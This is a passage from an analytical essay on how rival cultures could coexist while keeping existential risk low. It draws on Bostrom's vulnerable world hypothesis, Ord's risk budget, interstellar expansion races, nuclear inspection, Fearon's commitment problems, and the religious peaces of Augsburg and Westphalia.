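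The formula holds only if nothing else could prevent such a future. Its result is also not the chance that expansionists win, because an unchosen future could still contain many cultures. Competition produced thousands of kinds of plankton as well as a world of farmers. But the formula does show that someone who dismisses the danger needs definite beliefs about how the world will be organised or how well people will be able to defend themselves.

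### Do citizens lose when states compete?

*Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), by the political scientist Morgan MacInnes and colleagues, models a similar process in the history of states from ancient times onwards. In the model, as explained in The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on AI and political power, each way of organising a society gives its people a certain level of welfare and its state a certain strength. States that are too weak do not survive, so a society can choose only among the forms that are strong enough. A new technology can make stronger forms possible, which raises the strength a state needs to survive.

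Some invented scores show how this can hurt people. Suppose that a state survives only if its strength is within one point of the strongest possible form:

| Form of society | Strength | Welfare | Survives before the invention? | Survives after it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free towns | 5 | 8 | Yes | No |
| Kingdom | 6 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Free towns with the invention | 7 | 10 | Not yet possible | No |
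| Total surveillance with the invention | 9 | 3 | Not yet possible | Yes |

Before the invention, people could live in free towns with a welfare of 8. The invention makes better towns possible, but also a police state that can defeat them. Everyone ends up in the police state with a welfare of 3, although nobody used the invention foolishly and nearly everyone would have preferred the better towns.

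Technology can also push in the other direction. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford the best weapons, which concentrated power in its hands. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth became more equal. MacInnes's co-author Allan Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that technology only opens the door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through."

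MacInnes presented the work at the July 2025 workshop where Carlsmith also spoke. In *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, Schaeffer (2025), who was in the audience, could not tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong. The premises are close to platitudes, since few people would deny that institutions affect both welfare and military strength. The important claim is that competition is often fierce enough to leave states no choice, but the intensity of competition varies a great deal. Costa Rica, for example, has had no army since 1948 and has not been conquered.

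The next speaker, Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI, answered MacInnes directly. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, he used evolutionary game theory to argue that an equilibrium in which welfare survives exists when there are only two states. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* gives two-state competition as one example of conditions that can allow welfare to survive.

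A simple game shows how two competing states could both keep treating their citizens well. Each year, each state decides whether to treat its citizens well or squeeze them to pay for a larger army. If both treat them well, each state gets 3 points. A state that squeezes alone gets 5 that year, but its rival notices and does the same from then on, leaving both with 1 point a year. Squeezing therefore gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later year. Neither state will start if both value each year at least half as much as the year before.

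This answers the claim that competition must always degrade welfare, but competition could still do so in many cases. Two states that are already squeezing their citizens are also in equilibrium, because either would lose out by stopping alone. Restraint also gets harder with more players. In a world of thirty states, any one may squeeze its citizens in secret, and the others may disagree about who did it and who should respond. Having many small powers, which made a common enforcer less dangerous, could therefore make this kind of mutual restraint more fragile.

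### The race across space

Space could relieve the pressure, because communities that want different things could move apart. It could also start a race to settle it. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models a wave of settlers spreading from star to star. Each colony grows for a time and then launches ships to stars farther out. If nobody can enforce a claim to an unsettled star, a colony that pauses to enjoy its own star falls behind. After many generations, the colonies at the front will be those whose habits gave them the highest average speed, whatever they or their founders valued.

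A civilisation that spreads only slightly faster than its rival can end up with nearly all of the galaxy. Suppose two civilisations set out from stars four light years apart, and one spreads 1 per cent faster. In the direction away from its rival, the slower one has a four-light-year head start, which it loses after about 400 light years. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so the slower civilisation keeps only a small share of it, though that share is vast by human standards.

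A ship has about three and a half times as much kinetic energy at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light as at 99 per cent, but on a journey of a million light years it arrives only 9,100 years sooner. Settlers who planned to use a galaxy for billions of years would not care about such a short delay unless someone else might arrive first. Two such groups would both gain by dividing the galaxies in advance and travelling more slowly. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, likewise argues that the character of future settlers depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

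The amount of selection also depends on the length of each journey. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's settlers make short trips, which gives evolution many generations to act on. Crossing the Milky Way in hops of ten light years takes 10,000 generations. If one strain of settlers gains 0.1 per cent on the rest in each generation, its ratio to the rest grows by a factor of about 22,000. If a civilisation instead sends ships straight to distant galaxies, there may be only two or three generations, and the same advantage makes hardly any difference. The founders' values would then matter much more than the habits of the fastest settlers. The paper adds that its own model of long-range settlement was not designed for speed, so competition within the civilisation might change the strategy.

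The pressure might also stay at the frontier. In 1998 the computer scientist Wei Dai suggested to Hanson that each region would concentrate its resources on its border and leave the interior largely alone. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, but said that finding out would require a model. If Dai was right, a varied civilisation could survive behind a fast-moving frontier that had lost everything its founders cared about. Otherwise, the interior would be safe only if its inhabitants could defend it.

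### Could a slow culture defend its stars?

Many writers, including Forethought's, expect defence to be easier than attack across interstellar distances, because an attacker has to carry its forces for light years while the defender has a whole star's energy at home. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in most respects at about 80 per cent, and concluded that letting locusts spread without restriction might lose only about a fifth of the future's expected value. The expansion of the universe will also help defenders. Assadi notes that within tens of billions of years it will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them.

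Carlsmith is surprised that people say such things so confidently when nobody has fought wars of this kind. If defence proved weaker, peaceful cultures would have to arm themselves heavily against neighbours who enjoyed building weapons. The reader's 80 per cent is also a personal guess, and the reader pointed out an important problem with it. The most efficient structures for collecting a star's energy may be enormous and unable to dodge attacks, so a society might have to give them up to be safe.

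The attacker's goal also matters. Taking over a star system requires an army that can arrive, win and stay, but destroying a planet takes much less. A one-kilogram object moving at 99 per cent of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. If it came from four light years away, light from the launch would reach the target only about fifteen days before the object. A population spread over millions of small habitats might survive attacks that could wipe out one living on a single planet.

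In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that settling even the solar system would make human extinction more likely, though its supporters usually promise the opposite. Anyone able to deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one towards it. Settlers on different worlds would diverge politically and eventually biologically, with no higher authority to resolve their disputes. Deudney would therefore give up large-scale settlement, at least for now, and use space mainly to protect the Earth.

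This is a serious objection to treating space as the empty land that a framework of self-governing communities needs. It applies most strongly to the first few centuries, when all settlements would be within easy reach of each other. Defences that work between stars may not work between Earth and Mars, and a civilisation has to survive within one solar system before it can spread to others.

Some attacks might have no defence. Physicists have considered whether empty space might not be in its most stable state. If it isn't, a sufficiently advanced civilisation might be able to trigger a collapse that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The reader who favoured defence thought there was perhaps a 40 per cent chance that someone could eventually do this. A locust would gain no territory from it, but a group that hated the rest of the universe, or wanted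 to extort something from it, might find the threat useful. Secure borders would not stop such a collapse, so every civilisation within reach would depend on the restraint of all the others.

The easiest time to agree on that restraint is before the first ships leave. Until then, everyone who might break the rules lives in one solar system, where others can watch them. Afterwards, nobody can recall a ship travelling at nearly the speed of light, and its passengers may have descendants who never accepted the agreement.

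## How much coordination does existential security need?

Rival cultures need some common rules to survive together, but every rule limits how differently they can live. A civilisation that wants to stay plural should therefore look for the smallest set of rules that would let it survive. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on advanced AI, lists a version of this problem as an open question: how little intervention in other countries would keep the world stable?

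### A budget for risk

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) treats the risk of existential catastrophe as a budget for the whole of humanity's future. Each century spends some of it, and nobody can refill it. If the risk is p in every century, the chance of surviving n centuries is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Even a small risk per century makes long-term survival unlikely if it never falls. *What is existential security?* quotes Ord's example of a constant risk of 1 per cent per century. Humanity would then last another 10,000 years on average, about 5 per cent as long as it has already survived. Its chance of surviving would be 90 per cent over 1,000 years, 37 per cent over 10,000 years, and about 1 in 23,000 over 100,000 years.

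The total existential risk can stay low if the risk per century keeps falling. Suppose it is 1 per cent in the first century and falls by a tenth in each century after that, to 0.9 per cent, 0.81 per cent and so on. These risks never add up to more than 10 per cent. Ord calculates that humanity would then have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

The risk also has to start low and keep falling fast enough. If it started at 10 per cent and fell by a tenth each century, humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely would be only about 36 per cent. If it instead fell to half its starting level in the second century, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. Over longer periods, the chance of survival would shrink towards zero, because the sum of the risks would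 grow without limit.

Ord thinks a steady fall in existential risk may be easier to achieve than it sounds. An institution that investigates new dangers can lower the risk in many later centuries, and humanity may eventually run out of dangerous things to invent. A constant risk would be acceptable only if it were tiny. In an example from *What is existential security?*, a risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1 per cent over a trillion years.

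### Why more societies can mean more danger

Suppose each society in the world has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe that destroys all the others too. Few people would call such a society reckless. But the world's chance of survival depends on how many of them there are:

| Number of societies | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|
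| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 61% |
| 30 | 74% | 22% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.7% |

For a world of thirty cultures to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting five thousand years, each culture's risk would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million per year.

These figures assume that all societies are equally dangerous, the danger never changes, disasters in different societies are independent, and no society can protect itself from a neighbour's mistake. They also assume that the danger depends on the number of societies. If it came from lone attackers, dividing one world state into a hundred countries would not change the number of attackers. Having more societies increases the danger mainly when the danger comes from what governments decide.

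Some societies would be more dangerous than others, and a single reckless one can add more risk than all the rest combined. If 99 societies each had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing a global catastrophe and the last had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the world would have about a 36 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years. That is almost the same as with a hundred moderately risky societies. An agreement that only the 99 safest signed would reduce the risk very little.

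War could make having many societies even more dangerous, because the number of pairs that could fight grows faster than the number of societies. Ten societies form 45 pairs, but a hundred form 4,950. If each pair had a one in a million chance per year of starting a war that destroyed everyone, ten societies would have a 96 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, and a hundred would have less than a 1 per cent chance. Most pairs of countries never come close to war, so the real risk would grow more slowly.

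Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes the "unilateralist's curse": if enough groups can each take a dangerous step alone, one of them will probably misjudge it, even if they all have the same good intentions. Suppose an experiment would be disastrous, and each society independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 40 per cent with ten societies and over 99 per cent with a hundred.

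### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition".

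This condition has three parts. States cannot reliably stop every person who wants to break the law. No world authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result.

Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball:

| His name for the example | What happens | Who causes the disaster |
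|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | A few people who want mass destruction |
| Safe first strike | Whoever attacks first can destroy the enemy's weapons and escape retaliation | Powerful states that act from fear or for gain |
| Worse global warming | Greenhouse gases heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3 | Very many people who each do a little harm |
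| Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment turns the Earth into a strange form of matter | Scientists who had good reason to think it was safe |

He argues that humanity has avoided a black ball so far mainly through luck. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and physics, not human choice, makes these hard to produce. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo test to release as much energy as 6 million tons of TNT, but it released the equivalent of 15 million tons because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Scientists had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

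AI could create a danger similar to that of a safe first strike. Bostrom suggests that the leader in a race to build superintelligent AI might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a developer willing to take more risk.

He doubts that changing people's motives would do much to reduce the risk from easy nukes. If one attacker could kill everyone, cutting the number of would-be attackers from a thousand to five hundred would make hardly any difference. Since nobody knows in advance how many attackers a disaster would take, he guesses that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

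His general solution is much stronger policing and much stronger world governance. As an example of such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and alerts an officer if someone seems to be preparing an attack. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, so it could cover everyone for less than 1 per cent of world income. World governance would stop states from using the worst weapons and make every state guard against its own citizens using them.

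Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true. He also leaves open whether these powers would be worth their dangers. His definition of devastation includes disasters well short of extinction, such as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. Humanity could probably recover from the mildest of these. A civilisation that wanted only existential security could therefore accept weaker controls than one that wanted to prevent all such disasters.

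### Protection without a world police force

In his 2018 reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Robin Hanson doubts that individuals are becoming more dangerous and says he has yet to see data that show such a trend. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that weapons had become far more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equally lethal per dollar. The heavier weapons also needed large support teams. This is reassuring about the past, but less so about future technologies. The need for support teams would also be less of an obstacle if AI could do their work.

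Hanson's second objection is that people should not design governments around extreme and unlikely cases. He thinks anyone looking for new reasons to want more government should look equally hard for new dangers in it.

Better defences could reduce the need for either kind of control. If vaccines, air filters and disease monitoring made each society ten times less likely to cause a global catastrophe, a hundred societies together would pose the same risk as ten did before. Bostrom wants people to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. But he warns that destruction may remain easier than defence even when technology has advanced as far as it can.

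In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes mapping how possible technologies depend on one another, to identify civilization-destroying ones before anyone invents them. He cites Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes*, in which "tech locks" keep each community at the level of technology that suits it. One community may cross-breed maize but not edit its genes. Such locks would suit a world of many cultures, but someone would have to control them. A map of the most dangerous inventions would also be very useful to an attacker.

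Ćirković also recommends settling space, partly so that people can test risky technologies far from the rest of civilisation. If societies are far enough apart, some can survive when others are destroyed. Suppose three worlds each have an independent 1 per cent chance per century of destroying themselves, and survivors can always resettle an empty world by the next century. All three would destroy themselves in the same century only about once in a million centuries. But if there were also a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of a disaster that would destroy every world, civilisation would be a thousand times as likely to end that way. Dispersal therefore protects people much better from a local plague than from a war fought across space.

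### When the protection is the danger

A world police force would have risks of its own. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) points out that the rise of a lasting surveillance regime would itself be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. Any limit on total existential risk must therefore cover the risk of such a regime as well as the risk of extinction.

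Suppose a world has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an existential catastrophe, and surveillance would cut this to 1 in 10,000. If the surveillance system had a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of turning into a permanent tyranny, it would still raise the world's chance of avoiding both disasters for 1,000 years from 37 per cent to 55 per cent. But if the chance of tyranny were 1 in 1,000 per year, the world's chance of avoiding both would be 33 per cent, which is lower than without the system.

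Surveillance could also create some of the attackers it is meant to stop. Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Her persecution during China's Cultural Revolution makes her despise humanity and invite aliens to invade. Ćirković fears that tighter control would radicalise more people, whose attacks would then seem to justify even tighter control.

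His main illustration is fictional, and he does not estimate how many people oppression turns into would-be destroyers. This effect matters most when policing is unreliable. Policing that stops half of all attempts has no net benefit if it also doubles their number, but policing that stops 99 per cent still helps unless it makes attempts a hundred times as common.

Bostrom suggests building the system in advance but using it fully only in an emergency, since a new danger might leave only hours or days to respond. To prevent abuse, operating the system could require permission from several independent bodies. In a plural world, rival cultures could fill this role, and each would have a reason to stop the others from misusing the system. But any culture that could withhold permission to prevent abuse could also block the system during a real emergency.

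### Four common rules

If surveillance of everyone is too dangerous, rival cultures might start with a short list of rules for societies. Four are the most plausible candidates:

| Rule | Who argues for it | What a culture would have to give up |
|---|---|---|
| No war between members | Kant, Wendt, Alexander and Bostrom | Conquest, including holy war |
| Limits on technologies with which one group could destroy all | Bostrom, and Ćirković if a map can identify them | Some research, even for peaceful purposes |
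| Inspection | Bostrom, and most governments in the case of nuclear materials | Secrecy about its most dangerous sites |
| A way to settle disputes | Nozick and Bostrom | The final say in its own quarrels |

A ban on war would probably grow into rules about weapons, even though everyone can see an army cross a border. Bostrom notes that an agreement to scrap all nuclear weapons might also have to cover conventional forces, so that nobody gained a dangerous advantage. The members would also have to decide whether a cyberattack or money for a neighbour's rebels counted as war.

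Limits on technology are the most likely to expand, because each dangerous discovery adds to the list of things to restrict. The list would stop growing only if there were no dangerous technologies left to invent. Early limits could be modest, such as Bostrom's suggestion that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a machine for it. But if people could easily make nuclear weapons from common materials, the authorities would have to confiscate glass and batteries.

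These limits would also burden some cultures much more than others. A federation of farming villages would hardly notice a ban on gene-editing equipment, but a culture devoted to free inquiry would lose part of what it values most.

A court that settles disputes can widen its own powers, because it usually decides which disputes it may hear. In 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that European law took precedence over national law, although the founding treaty did not say so. Rivals would still need a body to settle their disputes. Bostrom argues that better policing within states does not settle disputes between them, and could make wars worse by helping governments tax and conscript their people.

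This minimum is much shorter than Forethought's list for viatopia, which also includes wealth, technology and trade. It would leave each culture free to choose its religion, schools and property laws, but also to mistreat its members. The minimum omits a right of exit because a society that traps its people may be harmless to everyone else. But if Ćirković is right that oppression creates would-be destroyers, even someone who cared only about survival would have a reason to add that right.

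Global security rules would leave more room for variety if they required results and let each culture choose its methods. For example, a rule might require every society to ensure that nobody in it can start a pandemic that could kill billions. A culture could comply by monitoring its laboratories or by having no laboratories. World inspectors would check each society's safeguards without watching its people. But this works only for dangers that require unusual equipment or materials. If people could make such a pathogen in an ordinary kitchen, every culture would have to monitor people's homes.

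### What nuclear inspectors can do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, already inspects some of the world's most sensitive sites. Its statute gives it the job of making sure that nuclear materials and equipment under its supervision serve no military purpose. In 2024 it applied its checks in 190 states and made more than 3,000 visits to over 1,300 locations.

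Inspecting these locations takes few people. Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors spent over 14,000 days there in 2023, equivalent to about 38 people on site every day. This is far less intrusive than making everyone wear a freedom tag.

The inspectors' powers have grown, but mostly within their original field. Basic agreements focus on the nuclear material a state declares. A newer agreement, the Additional Protocol, also helps inspectors look for hidden material. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, inspectors can enter some locations within 24 hours, and sometimes with two hours' notice. They made 3,011 visits in 2018, and the total had hardly changed by 2024. An inspectorate can evidently gain stronger powers without spreading into ordinary life, at least when it is looking for something as rare as enriched uranium.

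But the inspectors often cannot give full assurance. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that for 2025 the agency drew its broader conclusion, which covers hidden as well as declared material, for 75 states. The agency was still evaluating another 63 that had accepted the Additional Protocol. In Ukraine, the war prevented inspectors from checking some of the declared material.

War has damaged inspection even more in Iran. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors still had no access to them in November 2026. The material inspectors could not verify includes 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

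Iran and Western governments disagree about why inspectors have been kept out. According to an IAEA report (2026), Iran argued that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspection legally untenable. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that Iran still held this position in November. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and said no technical obstacle kept the inspectors out.

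Whichever side is right, the agency could report that it had lost track of the uranium but could not make Iran let its inspectors back in, because it has no force of its own. It can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto action there. The countries that did use force wrecked the enrichment plants, but nobody outside Iran could verify afterward what had happened to the uranium. A ban on war and a system of inspection therefore depend on each other. States will hesitate to disarm if they cannot check on their rivals, and to admit inspectors if they expect an attack.

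Inspection also works best against projects that take a long time. If inspectors had a 30 per cent chance each year of discovering a secret weapons programme, they would have an 83 per cent chance of catching one that took five years, but only a 3 per cent chance if it took a month. Biological weapons are a harder problem than nuclear ones for this reason, and the treaty that bans them has no inspectors. Bostrom adds that existing controls on biology mainly protect samples of dangerous microbes, although information and equipment increasingly matter more. He also points out that an attacker can look for a country with laxer rules.

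Penalties can deter a government that wants to stay in power, but not someone who is willing to die. So each society would have to stop such people before they acted, and the others would need a way to confirm that it could. Nobody has built such a system, and rivals may not have long to agree on one. The nuclear powers knew for decades that a crisis could destroy them, yet they agreed to only limited disarmament. Bostrom therefore thinks it would be a mistake to rely on them to work out new controls after a black ball appears.

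## What past settlements between rival groups show

Rival groups that agree on common rules have to keep them while their numbers, strength and beliefs change. Catholics and Protestants in Germany, Christians and Muslims in Lebanon, and the religious communities of the Ottoman Empire all tried to do this. Some of their arrangements lasted for generations, and others ended in long wars.

### Why rivals break deals they both want

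Wars are destructive, so there should nearly always be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states have equal chances of winning a territory worth 100, and each would suffer losses worth 20 in a war. Each can expect 30 on average from fighting, but would get 50 from an even split. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why states with sensible leaders sometimes fight anyway.

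One reason rival groups fail to reach a settlement is that they hide what they know. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning. The Japanese knew how much their army had improved, but Russia had no reason to believe their boasts, and proof would have given away Japan's plans. Russia made no serious concessions, and Japan attacked.

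Even rivals who hide nothing from each other may face a commitment problem, in which they prefer a deal to war but cannot bind themselves to keep it later. For example, an old power and a rising power dispute a territory that yields 1 unit of value a year. Both value each year's unit at 0.9 times the previous year's, so the territory's whole future is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 units. If they fought, each side would lose 0.5 units once, and the winner would keep the territory permanently. The old power would win a war today with probability 0.7, but from next year that probability will fall to q. As in Fearon's model, the rising power proposes terms each year, and the old power either accepts them or fights.

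1. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 = 6.5 to the old power.
2. Fighting next year would be worth 10q − 0.5. The rising power knows this and from then on will offer terms worth exactly that much. Seen from today, they are worth 0.9 × (10q − 0.5) = 9q − 0.45.
3. The most the rising power can add this year is the territory's entire yield, which is 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 9q + 0.55.
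4. The old power prefers peace only if 9q + 0.55 is at least 6.5, which means that q must be at least about 0.66.

If the old power expects its chance of winning a war to fall to 0.6, it will attack now. Yet both sides would gain from a permanent deal that gave it 0.7 units a year. The deal would be worth 7 to the old power, compared with 6.5 from war, and 3 to the rising power, compared with 2.5. But next year the rising power could cut the amount to 0.55, and the old power would have to accept, because by then a war would bring it no more than that. Both sides can foresee this, so the old power can't rely on a promise of 0.7.

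A sudden change is much more dangerous than a slow one. In this example, war breaks out if the old power's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.5 in a single year. If the same fall took ten years, the rising power could keep the peace by handing over most of the yield at first and gradually less. Making war more destructive helps little. Even if each side lost 5 in a war instead of 0.5, the old power would still attack unless its later chance of winning was at least 0.61, because the rising power could later use the old power's fear of war to demand more from it.

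Before the First World War, German leaders feared Russia's growing strength. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a deal would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing." He does not claim that this fear alone caused the war.

A concession can also shift power in a way that makes the next demand possible. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) argues that disputes over a prize nobody can divide, such as a throne or a holy city, are commitment problems too. Rivals could take turns or draw lots for a throne if each trusted the other to give it up when the time came.

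### Augsburg: peace between two faiths

The Holy Roman Empire was a union of several hundred territories, mostly in what is now Germany, under an elected emperor. In 1555, after two wars, its Catholic and Lutheran rulers agreed to stop fighting over religion. *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, the treaty text published by German History in Documents and Images, left most rulers free to choose either faith for their territory. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave. The phrase "whose the regime, his the religion" comes from a law professor who summed up the rule in 1586, according to the encyclopedia entry *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)*. Exceptions included cities where people already practised both religions, which had to keep both.

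This resembled a crude version of Nozick's framework, in which people had a right to leave but only two kinds of community to choose between. It also restricted persuasion more than his does, because no ruler could try to convert another ruler's subjects.

The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 covered only Catholics and Lutherans. Within a decade the ruler of the Palatinate, one of the seven princes who elected the emperor, had adopted Calvinism. Calvinists claimed that the treaty covered them because they followed a version of the Lutheran creed, but many Catholics and Lutherans disagreed. A powerful group therefore had little reason to trust the settlement. In 1619 a later ruler of the Palatinate accepted the crown of Bohemia from Protestant rebels, which helped turn a local revolt into the Thirty Years' War.

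The treaty also failed to settle who would own the Church's lands. It required any Catholic bishop who changed his religion to give up his office and territory. The two sides had not agreed to this rule, and the text records that King Ferdinand imposed it on the emperor's authority. In the 1580s the Archbishop of Cologne became a Protestant and tried to keep his territory. He was one of four Catholics among the seven electors who would choose the next emperor, so his conversion would have given Protestants a majority. Catholic armies drove him out of Cologne, which, like the Finnish islands, was worth fighting over because of what its owner could do with it.

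Both sides hoped the Church would reunite, and they agreed to keep the peace until it did. They also agreed that the terms would stay in force even if reunion failed, but each could still hope the final settlement would favour its side. In 1629, with his armies winning, Emperor Ferdinand II ordered Protestants to return all the Church lands they had taken since 1552.

The Peace of Augsburg had held for 63 years when the Thirty Years' War began in 1618. The war had political causes as well as religious ones. Bohemian nobles were defending their political rights, and Sweden and France later joined partly to weaken the Habsburgs, the emperor's family. The negotiators who ended the war in 1648 confirmed and repaired the terms of Augsburg, which stayed at the core of the Empire's religious law until 1803.

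### Westphalia: rights fixed to a date

The Thirty Years' War killed perhaps a fifth of the Holy Roman Empire's people. The two treaties that ended it in 1648, known as the Peace of Westphalia, dealt with weaknesses in the earlier Peace of Augsburg. Their text, in German History in Documents and Images, shows that they gave Calvinists the same rights as Catholics and Lutherans but still barred all other faiths.

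They also chose a date, 1 January 1624, and let each religion keep the Church property it had held on that day. This rule would become permanent if the faiths never reunited. The date could be useful without being fair, because neither side could change what it had owned in 1624 by growing, winning converts or conquering a neighbour. Becoming stronger therefore no longer gave either side a claim to more.

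People's rights to worship also depended on what they had practised in 1624. Catholics under a Lutheran prince, for example, could continue any public or private worship they had practised that year. Those who had not worshipped then, or who changed their faith later, could still pray at home, attend services nearby and send their children to schools of their own faith elsewhere. Rulers could not exclude either group from guilds, inheritances, hospitals or graveyards. Those who moved away could keep their property and return freely to manage it, which made the right to leave much more useful than it had been under Augsburg.

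Catholics had a majority in the Imperial Diet, the Empire's assembly of princes, bishops and cities. Under the new rules, the Diet split into a Catholic and a Protestant group whenever a religious dispute arose, and only an agreement between the two could settle it. The Protestants' share of the votes therefore made no difference in these disputes. The drawback was deadlock whenever the two groups could not agree.

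The negotiators found other ways to share what they could not divide. Four cities, including Augsburg, split their public offices equally between Catholics and Protestants. In Osnabrück, Catholic bishops and Protestant princes took turns ruling until 1802. Powell's argument implies that this kind of solution is possible when each side can trust the other to step down.

The Peace of Westphalia required all parties to defend it against anyone who broke it, whatever their religion. If a dispute went on for three years without a settlement, they had to help the injured side. According to the Library of Congress' *The Peace of Westphalia* (2017), the treaties became part of the Holy Roman Empire's constitution in 1654.

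Two later cases tested these rules. In 1697 the ruler of Saxony became a Catholic to be elected king of Poland, but his subjects stayed Lutheran. In 1731 the Archbishop of Salzburg called his Protestant subjects rebels and began expelling about 20,000 of them. He gave those without property eight days to leave, although the treaty allowed emigrants at least three years. Most of them found new homes in Prussia, so having somewhere to go protected them better than the treaty did.

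The Empire's members still fought one another. Prussia, for example, seized Silesia from Austria in 1740, which led to several wars. But they never repeated the religious war that began in 1618. The settlement lasted until Napoleon's victories led to a redrawing of Germany, which abolished nearly all the bishops' territories in 1803 and the Empire in 1806.

### What historians dispute about Westphalia

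The Peace of Westphalia (1648) let princes of the Holy Roman Empire make alliances, but not against the emperor or the Empire, and kept them subject to imperial law and courts. Textbooks on international relations often date the modern system of sovereign states to this settlement, in which rulers supposedly agreed not to interfere in one another's territory. In *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth* (2001), the political scientist Andreas Osiander argues that this account is largely imaginary, and the treaty's terms support his argument.

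The rival sides at Westphalia made peace by accepting common rules about how each would treat its own people, contrary to the myth that they agreed to leave each other alone. Straumann (2007), in *The Peace of Westphalia (1648) as a Secular Constitution*, therefore reads the treaties as a constitution that solved a deep religious disagreement by giving subjects an early form of religious liberty.

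Other scholars think that subjects gained less. Benno Teschke, as summarised by the Theopolis Institute, argues that Westphalia restored Augsburg's rule that the ruler decides the religion. The historian Georg Schmidt, in *The Peace of Westphalia as fundamental law of the complementary Empire-State*, argues that the rulers gave up this power in the negotiations. The settlement's text mostly supports Schmidt, but it also includes terms for subjects whose lord orders them to emigrate. Schmidt notes that the Habsburgs had to tolerate Protestants in only two of their own provinces, Silesia and Lower Austria. Teschke's description fits the rest of their lands quite well.

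Historians also disagree about whether the duty to defend the peace, or guarantee, had any effect. Schmidt says it did not lead foreign powers to intervene. Louis XIV of France used it to put pressure on the Empire but never formally invoked it, which would have required the agreement of Sweden and the emperor. Patrick Milton's *The Mutual Guarantee of the Peace of Westphalia* (2020) traces the guarantee's influence on European diplomacy. According to Christopher Close's review of Milton's 2023 book, Milton argues there that the guarantee made intervention more likely and helped make the rights of minorities enforceable.

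It is hard to tell how well a guarantee works from the number of interventions, because an effective one may never need to be used. Milton's evidence from inside the Empire is more direct. Its members often intervened in one another's territories to carry out court orders, usually by sending a commission and only sometimes an army. Two of the larger cases dragged on for years, and he finds that success was inconsistent.

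### Lebanon: fixed shares of a changing population

In 1943, as Lebanon became independent from France, its Christian president and Sunni Muslim prime minister made an unwritten agreement known as the National Pact. Christians would stop looking to France for protection, and Muslims would stop seeking union with Syria or a larger Arab state. The president would be a Maronite Christian, the prime minister would be a Sunni, and parliament would have six Christian members for every five Muslims. It soon became the custom for the speaker of parliament to be a Shia.

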